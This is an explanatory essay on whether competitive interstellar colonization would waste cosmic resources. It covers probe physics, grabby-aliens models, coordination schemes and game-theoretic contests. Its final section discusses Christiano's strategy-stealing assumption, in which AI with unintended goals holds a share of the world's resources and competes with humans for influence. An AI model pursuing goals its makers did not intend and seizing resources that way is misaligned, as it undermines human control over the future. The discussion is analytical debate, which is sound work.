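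A change of goals is more worrying than a breakdown. According to *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), a mutation that affects how probes recognize their own kind could produce predators that feed on the original probes and out-compete them. The share of lineages with changed goals grows with the number of generations. If one colony in ten thousand changed its goals each generation, 0.03% of lineages would have changed after three generations and 63% after ten thousand, even if the change gave them no advantage.

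### Reaching every galaxy from one star

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how colonists could skip most of the stops. In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury in about 31 years and turn half of it into a swarm of mirrors around the sun. The swarm powers fixed launchers, so each probe carries fuel only for braking. Most of a probe is fuel, and the part that lands and copies itself weighs 30 grams.

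A version with fusion rockets sends two 15-tonne probes at 80% of light speed to each of 762 million galaxies. The launches take six hours of the sun's output, of which the swarm captures a third. With antimatter for braking, 5-kilogram probes could travel at 99% of light speed. Launching 40 of them at each of 4.1 billion galaxies would take a little over two hours. If the part that lands had to weigh 500 tonnes, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years.

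These amounts are tiny on an astronomical scale. Six hours of sunlight is equivalent to about 90 trillion kilograms of mass, and the fusion probes weigh another 23 trillion. Mercury weighs more than a billion times as much as both together. Even the mirror swarm takes less than 0.1% of the planets' mass.

On arrival, the replicators would send probes to nearly every star in their new galaxy, so two or three generations would be enough to settle everything. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that selection would have little opportunity to act, that colonists would not tend to waste resources, and that the founders could control the whole project more easily.

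Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation depends heavily on the amount of dust between galaxies. As in Hanson's model, the number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance. They assumed that a probe could fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre and would therefore meet a fatal grain about once every 4 billion light years. About 31 probes would then be enough for one to reach the farthest galaxies. With ten times as much dust, it would take several hundred trillion. They called the dust estimate one of their most vulnerable assumptions. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies, so probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

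Somebody could also build locusts on purpose, even if family trees are short. Hanson had noted that a few colonists determined to win by any means could take the place of many generations of selection, provided there were enough of them at the start. This is easier if probes take few resources to launch, since a small group could then send its own. Armstrong and Sandberg saw that a dominant group might respond by sending "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the stars, so preventing a race could itself require colonizing quickly.

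Their plan was also meant to be feasible rather than fast. Sandberg acknowledged this in 2018 and set out to calculate how many resources a real race would use.

### The price of speed

Suppose a civilization has a mass R and can convert matter into energy without loss. It makes a share f of the mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. Relativity gives the energy of motion as (γ − 1)mc² for a probe of mass m, where the Lorentz factor, γ, is 1 at rest and grows without limit near light speed. The probes together weigh fR, so

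(γ − 1)fRc² = (1 − f)Rc²

and therefore γ = 1/f. Since v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), the speed is c√(1 − f²). A civilization that turns half its mass into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed.

The probes also need fuel to stop. Even with the best possible rocket, which converts all its fuel into light, the mass at launch must be at least γ(1 + v/c) times the payload. Multiplying this by γ gives the total mass needed to deliver each kilogram.

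| γ | Share made into probes | Speed | Braking factor | Total mass per kg delivered | Years to travel 200 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.87c | 3.7 | 7.5 kg | 231 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.94c | 5.8 | 17 kg | 212 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.995c | 19.9 | 200 kg | 201 |

Going from γ = 3 to γ = 10 takes more than ten times the resources and saves 11 years. This can still be worthwhile in a race, because the first to arrive gets the whole star, however narrow the margin.

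If two groups start together and can see what the other is doing, the richer one can always win by sending the same probes to the same places faster. But Sandberg found that the poorer group can arrive first if the richer one flies straight to the target. In his example, the richer group holds 80% of a solar system's resources and travels at 0.83c, reaching a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The poorer group can manage only 0.55c and would take 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and pools the resources it finds there.

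Sandberg called the richer group's direct flight a major strategic mistake, since that group could have claimed the nearby stars itself. Gathering resources first also fails if they take too long to process. Light needs 200 years for the trip, so a group that leaves more than 40 years late cannot beat 240 years. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that processing would take about 40 years. Over longer distances the delay matters much less, and gathering resources first is the better strategy.

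The energy a fixed fleet needs is proportional to γ − 1, so the volume racers must harvest is too, and the radius of that volume grows only as the cube root. Sandberg calculated that at γ = 100 million, the radius would be just 464 times what it is at γ = 2. But the volume would be 100 million times larger, and his formula leaves out the extra braking fuel. With that fuel included, an ideal rocket would need about 10²² kilograms to deliver 500 tonnes, which is roughly a seventh of the moon's mass but still very little compared with the mass of a star.

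Less efficient rockets would need much more mass. With Sandberg's figure for fusion engines, each probe would use about half the mass of Jupiter to deliver 500 tonnes at γ = 100. But racers may never reach such speeds. At γ = 12, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron, although a long, thin probe could survive up to about γ = 96.

Sandberg concluded that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, with some exceptions. One is when rivals have all reached the same maximum speed. They can then improve their chances of arriving first only by launching more probes, each of which acts like a lottery ticket. In the standard economic model of such a contest, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. Colonists can spend only what they already own, but such a contest is the clearest way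 for a race to consume a large fraction of resources even though each probe uses little.

### Probes that replicate on the way

Another objection to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is that their probes do nothing for most of the trip. A probe could instead collect matter as it flew, build copies of itself and spread out, so that a whole fleet arrived at a galaxy together. Suppose such a fleet leaves ten thousand years after an inert probe travelling at the same speed. By the time the fleet arrives, the inert probe's offspring can have settled at most a region ten thousand light years in radius, or about 4% of the disc of a galaxy 100,000 light years across. The fleet would take most of the rest, and researchers aboard might have made it faster along the way.

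In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2014) modelled similar probes, which scoop up thin gas and reproduce at set intervals to keep the expanding sphere equally dense. He found that civilizations with fast probes tend to dominate the universe even if they arise much less often than those with slow probes.

Pessimists about this scenario expect the travellers to burn a large part of the reachable universe as rocket fuel. Matter in space is nearly at rest, so a probe has to accelerate whatever it picks up. Because momentum is conserved, it has to send something else backwards to do this. If the exhaust is pure light, the probe uses γ(1 + v/c) kilograms of matter for each kilogram it gains, the same factor as for braking. At 99% of light speed, this is about 14 kilograms, of which 13 are lost as exhaust. At 99.9%, it is about 45.

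This shows that growing in flight is inefficient, but the total waste also depends on how much the travellers choose to collect. A fleet that gathered only enough to put one small probe near each star would leave almost everything untouched. The loss would be great if entire societies lived on board and kept growing. They would also have to find their fuel close to their path, because a 1% longer route would cancel the gain from travelling at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99%.

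### Does early use lose a factor of 10³⁰?

Sandberg's other exception was that colonists who leave with bad rules, or none, may fight or use up their resources too soon, because they cannot enforce an agreement once they are far enough apart. He thought the losses could be massive, since using resources early instead of in the far future could lose a factor of 10³⁰.

This number comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), which considers civilizations that want to compute as much as possible. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and every computer must erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. In 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its minimum of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the same energy will then erase about 10³⁰ times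 as many bits. A design that Sandberg and colleagues considered more realistic would run at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which reduces the gain to a factor of a few hundred million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this gets the physics wrong. A computer uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum, and one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature. For instance, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and put the resulting disorder into the cold body. None of the disorder has to go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature doesn't matter. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it.

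The reply removes most of the reason to think that using resources early is catastrophic in itself. Colonists who burn half of a star system's negentropy lose half, not nearly all, of what they could have done with it. Careless racers could still lose some of the later bonus by dumping heat into space while space is relatively warm.

But the same physics gives colonists another reason to expand. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that even inert matter is useful as the sky cools, because a civilization can build containers from it, trap some of today's radiation inside and later run engines on the temperature difference. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson added that computers use less negentropy per step when they run slowly, which is a reason to start as soon as possible. He also expected colonists to stay active enough to watch for attacks.

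## Grabby aliens and the renewed dispute over waste, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Hanson returned to waves of colonization to estimate how common they are and when humanity's descendants might meet one. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models *grabby* civilizations, which expand steadily, visibly change the space they fill and keep others from arising there.

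The model explains why we appeared so early in the universe's history. About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly two thousand times longer, so most of the time available for life still lies ahead. Our early arrival is even more surprising because advanced life probably requires several *hard steps*, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T rises as Tⁿ. With six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars.

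Grabby civilizations would explain why humans arose so early in the universe's history. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises in empty space has to do so before then. Other scientists have suggested instead that the planets of small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, but Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's.

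### Three parameters

The model needs a value for n, a rate at which grabby civilizations arise and a speed at which they expand.

Hanson and colleagues estimated n, the number of hard steps, from the history of life on Earth. The steps should divide Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years into n + 1 periods of equal expected length. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. They chose six as a cautious middle value and considered anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

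To estimate how often grabby civilizations appear, they treated today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This method doesn't require humanity to become grabby. They compared it to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you could probably jump, without actually jumping.

They inferred how fast grabby civilizations expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. In their simulations, such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, so slow ones should cover areas of our sky much larger than the full moon. We would see fast ones only shortly before they arrived. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilization a billion light years away reaches us a billion years before colonists traveling at half the speed of light, but only 110 million years before colonists traveling at 90% of it. Speeds below about a third of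 light speed fit the empty sky poorly, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed.

In simulations with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of waiting times until our descendants would meet another civilization runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With 12 hard steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Each civilization would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

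### What a quiet sky means now

In 1998 Hanson thought a colonization wave might leave a quiet sky behind after it passed. In the 2021 model, a quiet sky means that no wave has arrived, because a civilization that burned through its territory and died out would not, by definition, count as grabby.

The grabby aliens model does not determine what fraction of resources would be wasted. It leaves out the resources needed to reach a given speed, and Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what civilizations do after they meet. They still expect selection through competition to push expansion toward a common high speed, but reaching that speed could take few resources. With ideal engines, it takes only two kilograms in total to deliver one kilogram at half of light speed, although probes have to fly faster than the expansion front's average speed to make up for stops.

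The model also implies that a united civilization has a reason to hurry. If it starts at the same time as its neighbours on every side but expands 10% more slowly, it will end up with roughly 15% less volume than if it had kept pace. Some of the resources that colonists burn for speed might therefore be worth burning even if everyone at home agreed on a plan, and would not count as waste.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against civilizations that use the energy of whole galaxies but does not rule out a quiet expansion by machines, a possibility Hanson and colleagues had allowed for. If the changes colonists make are too subtle for us to have noticed, we cannot infer from the sky how fast the colonists move, though astronomers might look for long circular arcs where alien territories end. Others prefer the simpler explanation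 that life is very rare and nobody else is within reach.

### Waste at the border

In "An Alien War Nightmare", a 2022 post reproduced in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson considered what might happen after grabby civilizations meet. Military supplies, unlike seeds, do not multiply on arrival, and he guessed that moving them at more than about 2% of light speed might take enormous resources. He thought even that speed might be enough for an attacker to take a neighbour's whole territory before dark energy separates the galaxy clusters, in about a hundred billion years.

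That looks optimistic for the attacker. Light leaving today can reach 16.6 billion light years, so an army moving at 2% of light speed could cover only about 330 million light years. The galaxy counts in the 2021 paper imply territories between about 450 million and 3 billion light years across, so an attacker could overrun much of a small territory but only the edge of a large one.

Fear of attack could still waste resources. Each civilization would have to prepare before it knew anything about its neighbours, by taxing its interior and moving resources to the border. Hanson thought this might waste most of what was available. It would also require a government strong enough to collect the tax, so a singleton that stopped its own colonists from racing might waste the resources it had saved by spending them on defence.

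### Keeping everyone at home

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson describes a future in which there is no race to colonize space because the authorities prevent it. He expects government to keep growing in scale until a world government manages economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undermine that control by growing without limit, adopting other values and out-competing industries at home. Even one colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo all the government's earlier successes. The authorities might therefore ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable distance.

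A ban on space colonization would prevent a race but leave almost all the stars unused. It would also put a civilization at a great disadvantage if a grabby one arrived, though Hanson suspected that a threat a billion years away would have little influence on the decision. One commenter doubted that any government could enforce a ban forever, since people escape even from North Korea.

Hanson has also accepted that colonists without property rights would probably settle space too fast. A reader asked him about the US Homestead Acts, which gave public land to people who settled on it and which some economists blame for a wasteful rush. He answered that early settlers also build infrastructure that helps later ones, so it is hard to know whether homesteaders arrived too soon. Space seemed a clearer case to him because his model has little innovation or infrastructure. Accepting that settlement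 would be too fast does not establish how much would be lost.

### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses *evolutionary future* to mean a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Space colonists who devote everything to expansion might displace others in the same way.

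Assadi sees three possible ways out: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders. If competition is sure to prevail without any of them, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gave even odds at each step would get 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would need to be nearly 80% confident at every step that the remedy would exist. The formula does not measure waste, since colonists shaped by competition might have values we dislike and still waste very little.

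Assadi thinks coordination among independent powers may be a more promising remedy to promote than world government, which could become a global tyranny. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered locations, drew lots for them and moved one place along each day. They enforced the system themselves. Colonists could divide the stars just as easily, but they could not watch each other at close range as the fishers did.

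Rival powers might jointly build machines to do the monitoring. As a reason for caution, Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked honest but gave false results. The winning program could let an object containing very little fissile material pass as a warhead. The research organization Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) nevertheless proposed superintelligent surveillance aboard the probes. Each power would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the surveillance system.

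According to a 2025 argument, colonists who want to use the stars for something should be able to agree to avoid a race, even if some want happy people and others want paperclips, since all of them would rather waste less. Locusts, however, would lose from any such agreement. The only protection may be to stop them from arising or becoming powerful, which could require limits on reproduction, weapons or space travel. Whoever enforced those limits might become a tyrant or end learning and experimentation. A world of locusts might also have some value, according to the same argument, since minds able to build starships and outwit rivals may be conscious.

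One reply put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The 20% estimate assumes that everything is lost if attackers have the advantage.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

By 2026 the question of waste had become part of an argument about AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined that AI with goals its makers did not intend controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans might then hope to end up with 99% of the universe. Christiano drew on Jessica Taylor's argument that if humans form 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI. This argument assumes that humans can copy any strategy the AI might use and that the game is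 *unit-sum*, meaning the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson about his model on the Extropian list, challenged the assumption in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. In his example, A has a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both sides lose. A can press it, surrender or pass it to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Each side values its own victory at 3 and a joint loss at 0. A also values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

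B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button and 1.5 from passing, so B would press. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. A is at a disadvantage because it cares about what happens after losing, and it cannot copy B's indifference.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had nearly solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, the contest would mostly be over shares of a fixed total for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources. Dai answered that Hanson's paper made space colonization look more like a tragedy of the commons. Greenblatt thought this was possible but unlikely, because he expected few parties to have locust-like values, which would make negotiation easy.

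Easy negotiation would reduce the waste, but the assumption would still fail. In Dai's game, nobody presses the button, so nothing is wasted, yet the more altruistic side still gives up the prize. Another participant counted only two of the many possible failures in Christiano's essay as coming from games that are not unit-sum.

### More speed or more ships

Greenblatt also doubted that there was much to negotiate about. He tentatively thought that colonists could send an enormous number of probes at nearly maximum speed with a very small fraction of their resources, so burning more would not win them more. Dai first responded with an argument generated by a language model: because kinetic energy grows without limit near light speed, racers must turn almost everything they have into propulsion.

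This does not follow, because as a probe nears light speed, each further increase in speed takes more mass and saves less time. With ideal engines, a probe travelling to a galaxy ten million light years away at 99.9% of light speed needs 1,000 times its payload's mass and arrives 10,000 years after light would. At 99.99%, it needs 10,000 times its payload's mass and arrives 1,000 years after light. Even at the higher speed, sending 500 tonnes to each of four billion galaxies would take less than a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass.

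Dai conceded that the generated text was inconclusive and argued that colonists could still gain an advantage by sending more colony ships and warships. He illustrated this with a game between two players who each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2. If A burns an amount a and B burns b, A's payoff is

U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

A gains by burning more until the derivative, −1 + b/(a + b)², reaches zero. The players are in the same position, so a = b, which gives a = 0.25. Each burns half of its original resources and ends up with 0.75 instead of the 1 it would have had from a peaceful split. Together they lose a quarter of the two galaxies.

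This is the standard economic contest again, with a galaxy as the prize. If n players begin with equal shares of Galaxy 1, together they burn (n − 1)/n of a galaxy. As n grows, this approaches one galaxy, or half of the total resources.

These losses are so large because each player's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, so doubling your fleet helps just as much when everyone's fleets are enormous as when they are tiny. Suppose instead that shares depend on aʳ and bʳ, where r measures how strongly extra effort improves the odds. If r is less than 1, the players burn r times as much as before. At r = 0.1, doubling your effort improves your odds by only 7%, and two players together burn 5% of a galaxy instead of 50%. Greenblatt's view is in effect that r is close to zero once everyone has sent a reasonable number of probes. Dai's view requires that larger fleets keep winning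 more, which depends on how colonists would fight over a star.

The total also depends on how often colonists repeat the contest. One participant pointed out that most matter lies between home and the farthest reachable galaxies, and that by the time colonists had stopped to harvest it, the frontier might be far ahead. Dai replied that direct flights might be uncompetitive beyond about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. If colonists could also convert stars into energy quickly, for example with small black holes, colonies in the middle would still have new targets within range.

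In the worst case, every colony burns all its resources to reach the next stop, and only the outermost shell of the settled region survives. That shell would hold 70% of the region's volume if colonists crossed the region in three equal hops, but only 3% if they needed a hundred.

Another participant, who had spent some time on the question the year before, had once thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably squander most of a galaxy's resources, but had since lowered his probability to about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate the loss and are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of those resources. For instance, racers might use up most of the starlight available during the race, but crossing the Milky Way at close to light speed takes a little over 100,000 years, and in that time the sun radiates less than a hundred-millionth of its mass. This limit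 would not apply if colonists could use Dai's black holes to convert whole stars.

He also doubted that selection would produce locusts within a galaxy, because colonists could probably reach every star in one or two hops. He was less confident about travel between galaxies, and he thought that sending ever more ships to fight for each system might still be extremely wasteful. He thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way.
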